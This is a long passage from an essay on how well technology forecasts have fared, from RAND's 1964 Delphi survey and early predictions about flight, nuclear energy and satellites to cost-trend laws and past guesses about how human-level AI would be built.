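3. The researchers announced where the panel roughly agreed, which was on 10 items, and invited objections. They chose 17 of the other 39 to ask about again, with reasons for any unusual answers.
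4. Panellists saw the minority's reasons for the items still in dispute, and gave new estimates.

The panel's median date for the widespread use of drugs to change personality moved from 2050 in the second round to 2000 in the third and 1983 in the fourth. The 67-year shift may have had little to do with new arguments, because the researchers had reworded the question and the panel's membership had changed.

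The final medians can be compared with what happened:

| Forecast | Median year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide satellite communications | 1968 | Came true in 1969 |
| Simple, effective birth control | 1970 | The contraceptive pill was already on sale |
| Controlled nuclear fusion power | 1986 | No power station by then or for decades after |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | Did not happen |
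| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | Did not happen |
| Correcting some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 | First clear successes around 2000 |
| Commercial travel by ballistic rocket | 2000 | Did not happen |

The forecast about genes is the most impressive, because in 1964 nobody could change a patient's genes. The panellists described what the technology would do and roughly how it would work, and their date was nearly exact. The space forecasts were much less accurate. Gordon and Helmer combined all the panels' answers into a picture of 1984 that included a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus.

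The "high-IQ machines" that Muehlhauser found too vague to score also came from this survey. The automation panel's questionnaires defined them more strictly, as machines that could answer standard IQ tests printed in English and score above 150. This shows that a summary can make an old forecast look vaguer than it was. The panel's final median date was 1990, which was wrong because no machine could do this in 1990.

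None of the panels' final lists included the personal computer, the mobile phone or satellite navigation. The panellists expected powerful computers, but mostly pictured large central ones that served institutions. The internet is another major omission, unless a scorer gives partial credit for the science panel's forecast of a central data store, which Muehlhauser discussed.

The survey's second round included 49 items, one of which was shrinking electronics to the scale of molecules. That item is missing from the final list of 31, which kept telepathy, control of gravity and long comas as "a form of time travel". Continued shrinking of electronic parts later made personal computers and mobile phones possible. The researchers had used their own discretion in deciding which disputed items to pursue, so they probably dropped the item themselves.

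Gordon and Helmer wrote that a survey like theirs "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected" and has to concentrate on what people can extrapolate from the present. They also accepted that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions. The National Research Council reports a similar criticism of the Delphi method in general, that seeking agreement can suppress valuable information.

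The panels were very uncertain about dates. On average, the middle half of the answers spanned about as many years as remained until the median date. For an event with a median date of 2000, then 36 years away, the middle half ran from about 1988 to 2024. This range reflects uncertainty about when a named technology would arrive, but it doesn't account for technologies that nobody named.

### Who decides what was important

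Critics choose these omissions with hindsight, which is a serious problem for any measure of coverage. The five technologies that the 1937 report supposedly missed are famous as misses, so a test on those five alone would give it zero coverage, however well it did elsewhere. Adding the six clear successes from the report's own list raises coverage to 6 out of 11, or 55%. If a critic adds lasers, satellites, transistors and other inventions to bring the list to 30, coverage drops to 20%.

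Forecasters can also object that they never meant to cover everything. None of the committee's 13 inventions was a medicine, so it may have left out antibiotics because medicine was outside the project's scope, not because it failed to foresee them. Military secrecy kept some members of RAND's weapons panel from knowing about current projects and others from mentioning them.

The National Research Council objects more broadly that a forecast can be valuable without being accurate if it leads to better decisions. The 1937 committee's questions about cotton workers, for example, could have been useful even if the machine had spread more slowly. But a forecast cannot help anyone plan for a technology it leaves out, so omissions matter by this standard too.

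A fair test of what a forecast left out would start with a list of major inventions compiled by people who had not seen the forecast. They would need to choose a measure of importance in advance, such as sales, lives saved or number of users, because each would produce a different list. They would then remove any invention outside the subjects and years the forecaster had set out to cover.

The scorers would also have to decide how closely a forecast must match an invention. RAND's forecast of a central data store matches the internet if a similar function is enough, but not if the mechanism must also match. Reporting both scores would be better than choosing one.

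Finally, the scorers should divide the list into technologies already on sale, those that existed only as prototypes or published ideas, and those that depended on something still undiscovered. Otherwise, a forecaster could get a respectable coverage figure just by naming products already in the shops. The figure for the last group would come closest to measuring foresight of radically new technologies, but the group would be small. It would include only one of the 1937 report's five famous omissions, nuclear energy.

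## How some new technologies were foreseen

Leading experts doubted that people would soon fly or get useful energy from the atom, shortly before others did both. The doubters had better reasons than the famous quotations suggest, but they based their conclusions on particular materials, engines or reactions. Other forecasters foresaw more by reasoning from physical law, by pointing to something in nature that already did the same thing, or by extending a measured trend.

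### Powered flight

In *Is the Airship Coming?* (September 1901), Newcomb declined to say whether flight was possible and instead set out the difficulties. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight rises eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice as much. Newcomb concluded that the first successful machine would be made by a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He wrote that a machine for one man would need "some new metal or some new force".

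A larger aircraft of the same shape does have more weight on each square metre of wing, and designers still have to allow for this. But lift also rises with the square of speed, so a machine twice as large in every dimension can fly if it goes 41% faster, which takes about 41% more engine power per kilogram. An Airbus A380 takes off with about 680 kg on each square metre of wing, almost a hundred times as much as the Wright brothers' first powered aeroplane.

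Newcomb discussed steam engines and wanted a metal that, in a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick, would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. Aluminium is almost light enough, at about 1.1 tons, but no metal that thin is stiff enough. The Wrights used a petrol engine and got stiffness from the shape of the structure, bracing two cloth-covered wings with struts and wires as engineers brace a bridge.

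Newcomb raised another objection on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) quotes him asking how a pilot travelling at several hundred feet per second could stop, since he would fall as soon as he slowed down. The Wrights' machine flew at only about 45 feet per second, and glider pilots had been landing safely for years. The brothers made between fifty and a hundred glides in July and August 1901, according to the Library of Congress' *The Wilbur and Orville Wright Papers*. Newcomb still reprinted the essay in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), eight months after the Wrights had flown 24 miles without landing. Few people had seen that flight, and many who read about it did not believe it.

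He did better on airships. He thought inventors might well build a steerable balloon, but that it would be far too bulky for ordinary passengers and freight. Airships carried paying passengers for a few years before each world war, but never became an ordinary way to travel.

Wilbur Wright knew far more about flying than Newcomb did, but he was also wrong about the date. In a speech in Paris in November 1908, he recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. Great Aviation Quotes and Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* both give the figure of fifty years, but they word the quotation differently, so neither is reliable for his exact words. Wright was also recalling a remark from seven years earlier.

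He had good reason in 1901 to expect a long wait. The brothers had designed their gliders from published tables of air pressure, and *The Beginning of Human Flight* says that two years of experiments convinced them the tables were useless. But the Wrights then built a small wind tunnel, tested more than a hundred wing surfaces in it during the winter of 1901–02, and had their own tables within months.

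Wilbur Wright judged what remained to be done much better than he predicted the date. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a speech to engineers in Chicago in September 1901, he said that inventors already knew how to build good enough wings and engines, and that the only serious problem left was how to balance and steer. He claimed in Paris that his mistake about the date had put him off prediction ever since, but this wasn't quite true. In January 1908, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he was still defending a forecast that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel eighteen months later, but Wilbur had demonstrated his own machine in France by then, and could have replied that Blériot's solution was not independent.

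After his unmanned models had flown, Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, wrote in 1897 that he had shown mechanical flight to be practicable and that "the great universal highway overhead" would soon open (reprinted by the Library of America, 2013). He was right, but his own full-sized machine crashed twice in late 1903. Invention & Technology's *The Feud Between The Wright Brothers & The Smithsonian* quotes the army's observer, who concluded that a useful machine still seemed to need years of expert work, though the Wrights flew nine days after the second crash.

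The army's observer was partly right, because the Wrights needed about two more years to make their machine practical. By 1911 the young pilot Atwood had flown from St. Louis to New York. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* asked what Newcomb, who had died in 1909, would have said about a machine that used no new force or material.

### Nuclear energy

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that hopes of getting power from transforming atoms were moonshine. Reports agree about his opinion but differ in their wording. *Nature* printed "the merest moonshine" (Backreaction, 2011), while *The Times* printed "talking moonshine", according to Today in Science History.

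Backreaction defends the remark as reasonable in its context. Rutherford was discussing experiments at his own laboratory, where John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton used an accelerator to fire protons at atoms. At 250,000 volts, they got roughly one fast particle from lithium for every billion protons fired. That particle carried over 8 million electronvolts, many times the energy of the proton that produced it. But accelerating the billion protons had taken 250 trillion electronvolts, about 30 million times as much as came out.

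According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, Rutherford understood better than anyone how much energy the nucleus held, and feared that people might release it before they had learned to live in peace. But he was a poor guide because he warned against expecting power from atoms in general when his evidence was about particle beams.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Germany to London, read the report in *The Times*. By his own later account, he thought of a way around the problem while waiting to cross a street. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in 1932, also in Rutherford's laboratory. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it as it repels a proton. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, then eight, without anyone supplying fresh energy for each collision. After 81 doublings there would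 be about 2.4 trillion trillion neutrons, close to the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235.

The street-corner story depends on Szilard's memory, but he described the chain reaction in a patent application in 1934. As Popper's argument allows, he could describe what the missing element had to do without knowing which element would do it. He considered beryllium and later experimented with indium. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping the patent secret, that there was no longer any need to maintain it. That same month, chemists in Berlin found the first evidence that uranium nuclei split.

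Much earlier, the novelist H. G. Wells had forecast both atomic energy and atomic bombs dropped from aeroplanes, as The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* notes. He did so in *The World Set Free* (1914), which Szilard had read. Unlike real atomic bombs, Wells's kept exploding for days, because he modelled them on the slow release of energy from radium. He had expected less of aeroplanes in his forecasts of 1901, which mentioned them only in a footnote.

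### Reasoning from physical law

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published his theory of spaceflight in 1903, before anyone had flown a liquid-fuelled rocket. He started from the conservation of momentum. When a rocket of mass *m* throws out a small mass d*m* at exhaust speed *v*ₑ, it gains a speed of *v*ₑd*m*/*m*. As it burns propellant it gets lighter, so each further kilogram of exhaust adds more speed than the last. Adding up all the gains produces the rocket equation:

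Δ*v* = *v*ₑ ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

Here Δ*v* is the total change in speed, *m*₀ is the mass at the start and *m*₁ is the mass when the propellant has run out. A rocket therefore needs a mass ratio of *m*₀/*m*₁ = e^(Δ*v*/*v*ₑ).

A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.8 km/s. The table shows what reaching that speed requires if the rocket loses nothing to gravity or air resistance.

| Exhaust speed | Mass ratio | Launch mass left for everything except propellant |
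|---|---|---|
| 1 km/s, better than a common gunpowder rocket | About 2,400 | 0.04% |
| 2.5 km/s, an early kerosene and oxygen engine at ground level | About 23 | 4.4% |
| 4.4 km/s, a good hydrogen and oxygen engine in space | About 6 | 17% |

Someone who knew only gunpowder rockets could reasonably think orbit was out of reach. Tsiolkovsky saw that reaching it depended mainly on exhaust speed, and he proposed burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen. Ignoring gravity and drag, an exhaust speed of 4.4 km/s leaves a sixth of the launch mass for tanks, engines and cargo. At 2.5 km/s, less than a twentieth is left, which is very hard to achieve with a single-piece rocket, so engineers build rockets in stages and drop the empty tanks on the way. Gravity and drag raise the speed change needed for a real launch to about 9.4 km/s, which reduces the two shares to about 12% and 2.3%.

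The Soviet rocket that launched the first satellite in 1957 burned kerosene, not hydrogen, but Tsiolkovsky's conclusion still held because his equation applies to any propellant. The equation could not be used to predict when a satellite would be launched, and the launch came 54 years after his paper.

Arthur C. Clarke used another piece of old physics in "Extra-Terrestrial Relays", an article he published in *Wireless World* in October 1945. Long-distance radio relied on reflections from the upper atmosphere, which were erratic and did not work for television. Clarke proposed relay stations that would circle the Earth once a day above the equator and so appear to hang still in the sky. Newton's law of gravitation fixes the size of that orbit:

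*r*³ = *GMT*²/4π²

*GM* is the strength of the Earth's gravity, 3.986 × 10¹⁴ m³/s², and *T* is the time the Earth takes to turn once relative to the stars, 86,164 seconds. The result is *r* = 42,164 km from the Earth's centre, or about 35,800 km above the ground. Clarke gave 42,000 km. Three stations spaced evenly around that circle can cover nearly the whole Earth except the polar regions. Herman Potočnik had described a space station in the same orbit in the late 1920s, so Clarke's contribution was mainly the relay network.

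In 1945, Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying radio signals through space stations that would hold a fixed place above the equator. He expected the stations to have crews, with living quarters, laboratories, and regular rockets bringing supplies and relief crews. That was a sensible assumption at the time, because radio equipment used glass valves that burned out and had to be changed by hand. The transistor, which Bell Labs demonstrated two years later, helped make crews unnecessary. Syncom 3, the first satellite to hold a fixed place above the equator, was uncrewed.

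Clarke's date was also wrong. In a letter to the same magazine earlier in 1945, he had put such satellites perhaps half a century ahead, but Syncom 3 reached its orbit in 1964. Gravity determined the height of the orbit and how much of the Earth was visible from each station, but Clarke had to guess from what he knew who would repair the radios and how soon two governments would start competing to build rockets.

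### Arguing from an existence proof

An existence proof is an existing thing that shows a function is physically possible. Birds were the existence proof for flight. Wilbur Wright wrote to the Smithsonian in May 1899 to ask for books on flight. In the letter, reproduced as *Information, Please*, he said he was convinced that human flight was "possible and practicable" and only a question of knowledge and skill, and he called birds the best-trained gymnasts in the world.

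Newcomb drew the opposite conclusion from the same birds. He observed that insects fly in enormous numbers, but that the largest flier, the condor, weighs much less than a man and reportedly struggles to take off after a heavy meal. He took this as a sign that a man-sized machine would be too heavy to fly. But birds showed only that something as heavy as a condor could fly, not whether a machine ten or twenty times heavier could.

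The condor was poor evidence of a limit on the size of flying machines. It showed how large a living bird had grown on muscle power, and a petrol engine produces far more power for its weight than muscle can sustain. The limit was wrong even for animals, because palaeontologists later found flying reptiles that probably weighed more than 200 kg. A known example shows that something is possible at a certain scale, but larger ones may also be possible.

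A forecaster also has to decide which features of the example matter. Roger Bacon copied the flapping of birds. In the Chicago speech, as *The Wright Brothers* quotes it, Wilbur told the engineers that anyone who merely watches a bird supposes it has to think only about flapping its wings, when this is a very small part of its mental work. The Wrights left out the flapping and copied the way birds twist their wings to keep their balance. They could tell which feature to copy only because they had experimented with gliders. For thousands of years, people had been able to see from birds that flight was possible, but they couldn't learn just by looking how to do it or how long it would take.

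### Possible, with no date

The Sun runs on nuclear fusion, which shows that fusion power is physically possible. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. RAND's panel later predicted 1986. In December 2022 an American laboratory finally got more energy out of a fuel pellet (3.15 megajoules) than its lasers had put in (2.05 megajoules). The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, however, and no fusion power station has yet supplied electricity to a grid.

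The Sun is also a less helpful example than it seems. Its own gravity holds its fuel together, and it produces heat more slowly per kilogram than a human body does. A fusion power station has to hold its fuel together without that gravity and produce heat at a far higher rate per kilogram. The Sun proves that fusion can release energy, but not that engineers can build a reactor that a power company would want to buy.

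Eric Drexler combined the same two kinds of argument in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed molecular manufacturing, in which tiny programmable machines would build products by guiding molecules into place one by one. As an existence proof, he cited the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins from genetic instructions. He argued that since cells already contain molecular machines that build other molecular machines, engineers could eventually make better ones from stronger materials.

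The chemist Richard Smalley objected that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat to handle single atoms in such a small space, and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers and positioned reactive molecules much as enzymes do. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can make only materials that chemistry in water allows. This is the condor problem again, because ribosomes show that molecular machines can make proteins, but not whether any could make diamond or steel. Chemists have since built simple molecular motors and switches, but forty years after the book nobody has built anything like Drexler's general-purpose machine. That doesn't show that such a machine is impossible, and because Drexler's argument sets no date, it could remain unrefuted indefinitely.

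Some technologies are possible, but nobody ever builds them. In *Technological predictions*, Wang quotes the chemist Irving Langmuir, who said in 1950 that there was "no fundamental reason" why people could not travel through a vacuum tube at 2,000 to 5,000 miles an hour. Langmuir may well have been right about the physics, but a tunnel across America would also have to be straight, airtight and worth its cost, and nobody has built one in the 76 years since.

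### Extending a performance trend

Trend extrapolation can at least produce a date. It can also cover devices that don't exist yet, provided the forecaster measures how well a job gets done and not a property of the current machine. The number of relays in a calculator is no use for forecasting once calculators stop using relays, but the cost of a calculation can still be compared from one kind of machine to the next.

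In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) collected prices and speeds for 253 calculating devices. He divided the history of computing into seven overlapping stages: calculation by hand, mechanical calculators, electromechanical calculators, relays (switches that an electromagnet opens and closes), vacuum tubes, transistors, and microprocessors. The inflation-adjusted cost of a given amount of computing fell about seven trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006, and from the 1940s onward it fell fast through every change of device.

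Nordhaus's figures can be used to test a hypothetical forecast of the cost of computing. From 1945 to 1955, the cost fell at a continuously compounded rate of 45% a year. In 1955, computers ran on vacuum tubes and the microprocessor had not been invented, but a forecaster who simply extended that rate for fifty years would have predicted a six-billion-fold fall. By Nordhaus's rates for the later decades, the cost actually fell about 17-billion-fold, so the forecast would have been off by a factor of less than three.

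She would also have been lucky, because the slow and fast periods happened to cancel out over the half century. The rate dropped to 22% a year between 1975 and 1985 and then rose to 74%. A forecaster who extended the 22% rate from 1985 would have predicted a 75-fold fall in cost over the next twenty years, when the actual fall was more than 700,000-fold. A forecaster in 1940 would have done far worse, because computing had improved by about 3% a year before the Second World War, and Nordhaus puts the break in the trend at around 1944. Extending the 3% rate from 1940 to 2006 gives a sevenfold fall in cost, which is too small by a factor of roughly 100 billion.

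People can also forecast a technology's performance correctly without knowing what that performance will make possible. In 1950 Alan Turing expected computers to have about a billion bits of memory by 2000. *Computer History* mentions this prediction among the forerunners of Moore's law. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, and many home computers sold in 2000 had 128 megabytes. But Turing also expected a computer with that much memory to pass for a human in a five-minute typed conversation about 30% of the time, and no program in 2000 could do that reliably.

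### Moore's law, Wright's law and a random walk

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and he expected this to continue. Researchers now use his name for a more general claim, that the cost of a technology changes by a constant percentage each year:

*p*ₜ = *p*₀e^(*μt*)

Here *p*₀ is the starting cost, *p*ₜ the cost after *t* years, and *μ* the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the technology is getting cheaper.

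Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, had proposed a different rule in 1936 after studying the cost of making aeroplanes. In Wright's law, cost depends on how many units manufacturers have ever made, *x*:

*p* = *Bx*^(−*w*)

*B* is the cost of the first unit, and *w* determines how quickly manufacturers learn. If *w* is 0.32, cost falls by 20% every time total production doubles. Wright considered only cheaper ways of making a fixed design, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out, so his evidence didn't cover new kinds of aircraft. Later researchers extended the rule to whole industries.

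Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws and several rivals on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They used hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available up to a past year and comparing it with what happened next. Wright's law did best, but Moore's was close behind because total production usually grows exponentially. If production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts cost by 20%, cost falls at a steady rate of about 11% a year, which is the pattern Moore's law describes.

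Moore's law is easier to use for predicting dates, because Wright's law requires a forecast of production first. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested Wright's law on 51 products but assumed that future production was already known, which it never is in a real forecast. The advantage of Wright's law is that it can answer policy questions, such as how much cheaper solar panels would get if governments bought twice as many, provided that making more of a product actually lowers its cost.

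*From Sputnik to Starship*, which applies Wright's law to rockets, shows how much the production forecast matters. Its central estimate is that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040. This assumes that the mass launched keeps growing by 13.3% a year, the average since 2010. The study starts from 2010 because costs seem to have begun falling faster with experience around then. A forecaster who fitted the same law to the data up to 2009 would therefore have expected slower progress.

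Neither law, as written, shows how far a forecast is likely to miss. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned Moore's law into a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

The logarithm of the cost, *y*, moves each year by the usual amount *μ* plus a random shock *n*ₜ. A bad year permanently shifts the path, and the next forecast starts from wherever the cost has ended up. If *K* is the typical size of a shock, *m* the number of past yearly changes that the forecaster has used to estimate *μ*, and *τ* the number of years ahead, then the expected squared error is proportional to:

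*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term in the bracket comes from future shocks, which add up even if the forecaster knows the trend exactly. The second comes from her having to estimate the trend, because a small mistake in the slope causes a larger error with each year ahead. The second term is larger than the first when she forecasts further ahead than her data go back. With five past changes, the bracket is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for one twenty years ahead, so the typical error is about nine times as large at twenty years.

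Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing and beer. With *m* set at five, they could make 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Adding one number to account for this made the model match the errors well, but the researchers had chosen that number to fit those same errors.

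They then forecast the price of solar modules, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been falling by about 10% a year. The model gave a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Its middle estimate for 2024 works out at about 27 cents per watt in 2013 dollars. The actual price that year was around 10 cents before adjusting for inflation, well below the middle estimate but within the model's 95% prediction range.

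Farmer and Lafond's test is better evidence than most forecasters can offer, but it was easier than real forecasting in one respect. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole period, including American nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to drop. Farmer and Lafond say that leaving out various data sets made little difference to their basic results. They also found signs that, more than about eleven years ahead, progress tended to be slower than the model predicted.

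### When trends end

The first Wright aeroplane flew at about 31 miles an hour in 1903. In 1976 an American SR-71 spy plane set the speed record for crewed jets at 2,193 miles an hour, so speeds had grown by about 6% a year for 73 years. That record still stands. If the growth had continued, the record would now be around 40,000 miles an hour, well above the speed needed to leave the Earth. Faster aircraft get extremely hot and burn a lot of fuel, and missiles and satellites took over much of the work that air forces had wanted fast aircraft for.

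Sometimes one trend ends while a broader one continues. The clock speed of processors, the number of steps a chip takes each second, rose for decades and then levelled off at a few billion in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot. Manufacturers instead put several processors on each chip, and programmers had to split their work into parts that could run at the same time. Computing per dollar kept rising. A forecaster who had followed clock speed instead of cost per calculation would have wrongly announced the end of progress.

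The random-walk formula gives wider ranges for later dates, but it can't show when a particular trend is about to stop. Unless the forecaster knows of a physical or economic limit, the years just before a trend ends can look like any others.

### Successes without a denominator

Rockets, relay satellites and aeroplanes are well-known examples because they worked. They show that forecasters can foresee devices unlike those of their day, but not how often the methods succeed. Measuring that would require collecting every claim from, say, 1950 that no physical law forbade some invention, including the claim about Langmuir's tube, and counting how many of the inventions exist.

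The closest thing to such a count for forecasts in general is an informal judgment by Wang, who read a book of predictions from *Popular Mechanics*. He judged that most of the predictions from before 1950 had come true and that most of the later ones had not, except in communications. He described the book as whimsical and unsystematic, and its compiler presumably chose predictions that were fun to read.

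Only the studies of cost trends tested a method on many cases, and the researchers chose technologies mainly because data were available. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of figures for both cost and production. A product that nobody managed to make or sell has no such figures, so fusion power stations and molecular assemblers could not have appeared in the data, however many people had predicted them.

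## What forecasters expected advanced AI to be built from

Forecasters can predict the price of solar panels by extending a record of past prices. For most of AI's history, people forecasting human-level machines had no comparable record, because no existing machine could do what they were forecasting, even badly. They first had to guess what such a machine would be built from, and hardly any of them guessed a program that learns by predicting the next word of a text.

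It is too early to call most of those guesses right or wrong. LLMs now hold conversations, write software and do much of the other work the forecasters had in mind. But nobody has built a machine that can do every human job, and researchers disagree about whether a language model could become one. Forecasters who backed another design may still be right about how such a machine will be built.

### Turing's child machine

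In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing guessed that a handwritten program for an adult mind would need about a billion binary digits. Sixty people working at his own rate of a thousand digits a day would need fifty years to write it, even if they threw nothing away. He therefore proposed programming a child's mind and teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Teachers would train the machine with rewards, punishments and instructions in a simple language. If it learned badly, the experimenters would change it and try again, in a process much like evolution but faster.

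Turing predicted that by 2000 computers would hold typed conversations that people could not reliably tell from a human's. Computers can now do this, at least for five minutes, but his date was more than twenty years too early. In an experiment Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025, judges typed to a person and to a language model, GPT-4.5, at the same time. When the researchers had told the model to play a character, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time.

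Turing was more accurate about how thinking machines would be built than about when. Engineers start with a fairly simple program and let it learn nearly everything, and they use rewards in the later stages of training. But Turing thought that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a child. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while the largest models learn from more than ten trillion, about 100,000 times as many, and most of that learning involves no teacher. Turing also left parts of the design open. He suggested that the machine might have a complete system of logic built in, which LLMs lack, and he could not decide whether to start by teaching it chess or English.

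### Copying the brain

Ray Kurzweil expected engineers to get the software for human-level AI by reverse-engineering the brain. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that scanners would show the working brain in increasing detail, eventually with the help of tiny robots in its blood vessels. Researchers would work out what each region did and write programs that did the same. He expected good models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and a machine that could pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029.

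That date has not arrived, but it looks much less eccentric than it once did. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, only 9 of 123 respondents thought machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence within 25 years. Fifty said it would take more than 50 years, and another fifty said it would never happen.

Kurzweil's prediction about how AI would be built has held up poorly so far. The artificial neural networks inside LLMs are loosely inspired by nerve cells, but nobody derived them from brain scans, and the scanning robots he expected do not exist. If a machine does pass the Turing test by 2029, he will have been right about the function and the date but wrong about the mechanism. He based the date largely on the falling cost of computing, which helps any design that needs a lot of computing.

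The economist Robin Hanson took the idea of copying further in *The Age of Em* (2016). An "em" is an emulation of a particular person's brain. To make one, engineers would scan the brain cell by cell, model how each type of cell responds to signals, and run the whole network on a fast enough computer. They would not need to understand intelligence, because a faithful copy would think even if no one knew why.

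Hanson guessed that ems would arrive within about a century, before any other kind of human-level AI. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their specialities had come in the previous twenty years, and they typically said 5% to 10% of the way to human ability. At that rate, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries.

Hanson's estimate of how fast AI would progress now looks far too low. Language models do a great deal of human work, while nobody has emulated even a mouse's brain. In 2024 researchers published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has some 600,000 times as many, and a wiring map does not show how each cell behaves. Hanson's forecast still has about ninety years to come true. But most of his book is about what ems (emulated human brains) would lead to, such as what they would earn and how they would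 live, and he derived many of these conclusions from ems having human minds. If another kind of AI comes first, those conclusions may never apply.

### The experts of 2012

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked researchers which approaches might contribute most to "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They wrote to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. Respondents could choose any number of the 17 options.

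| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Designs that combine several mental abilities in one system | 42.0% |
| Methods that brain researchers discover with computer models | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Very large datasets | 35.5% |
| AI with a body | 34.9% |
| A method that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Emulating a whole brain | 29.0% |
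| Programs that evolve | 29.0% |
| Another method that some researcher already knows | 23.7% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| The theory of algorithmic complexity | 20.7% |
| None, because no approach will ever help | 17.8% |
| Swarms of simple agents | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
| Bayesian networks, which link probabilities | 2.6% |

An LLM is a neural network trained on a very large dataset using fast hardware. Those three ingredients ranked fourth, fifth and sixth in the survey, and at most 35.5% of respondents chose all three. Cognitive science (the study of how people think) ranked first but has contributed much less to today's models.

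The experts did not do badly, but the question was easy to get partly right because respondents could choose several approaches. The shares add up to about 473%, so the average respondent chose nearly five. Müller and Bostrom attached little importance to the list, which they called an eclectic mix. They included it partly to make respondents think about what building advanced AI would involve before giving a date. The first questionnaires went out in November 2012, just after AlexNet, a neural network, had won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Neural networks would probably have ranked higher if the survey had taken place two years later.

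It is hard to say whether the third of experts who expected a still-unknown method to help were right, because the answer depends on how specifically a scorer describes the method. Google researchers published the transformer, the type of network inside today's LLMs, in 2017, so nobody could have named it in 2012. But the transformer is a neural network, and those had been around since the 1950s.

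Some of the percentages reflect who replied more than they reflect expert opinion. None of the 29 respondents from a list of highly cited AI authors chose whole brain emulation, while 46% of the 72 from two conferences on general AI and its risks did. Those about 33 people were roughly two-thirds of everyone who chose it.

The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Nothing met the definition in 2022, which is consistent with a 10% forecast, and the other dates are still ahead. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches respondents favoured and the dates they gave. Respondents may have based their dates on something other than a design, such as the growth of computing power, or they may have guessed. Müller and Bostrom mention that predictions of AI tend to land about 25 years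 ahead regardless of when they are made, and 2040 was 27 or 28 years away at the time of the survey.

### Bostrom's five routes

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom discussed five routes to an intellect far beyond any human's: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological improvement of human brains, links between brains and computers, and better networks and organisations. The approaches to artificial intelligence he covered included imitating evolution, borrowing from the brain, Turing's child machine, and a "seed" program that would improve its own design. He did not commit to one design, and argued that having several routes makes it more likely that at least one succeeds.

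Bostrom's reasoning gives weight to more than one branch, which guards against the mistake people made with the incomplete fault tree. It also makes his list almost impossible to refute, since any computer program that became superintelligent would count as the first route. LLMs come closest to the child machine. Bostrom gave no firm date, and he thought the experts in his survey had put too little weight on late dates. Nobody has built a superintelligence by any route, so neither the function nor the date is settled.

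### Backing the design of the day

Other forecasters assumed that the AI of their time would keep improving. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He had in mind programs that searched through possibilities and manipulated symbols by written rules, like those he had helped build. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers around logical inference. The project produced working machines, but ordinary computers soon overtook them. In Müller and Bostrom's later survey, only about a fifth of respondents ticked logic-based systems.

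Simon was bolder than most of his colleagues. Müller and Bostrom reprint a poll, published by Donald Michie in 1973, of 67 British and American computer scientists, none of whom could have been thinking of a language model like today's. Only 1% expected adult human intelligence in a computer within ten years, and 17% chose twenty years. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered thought it negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial.

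### What 2026 Looks Like

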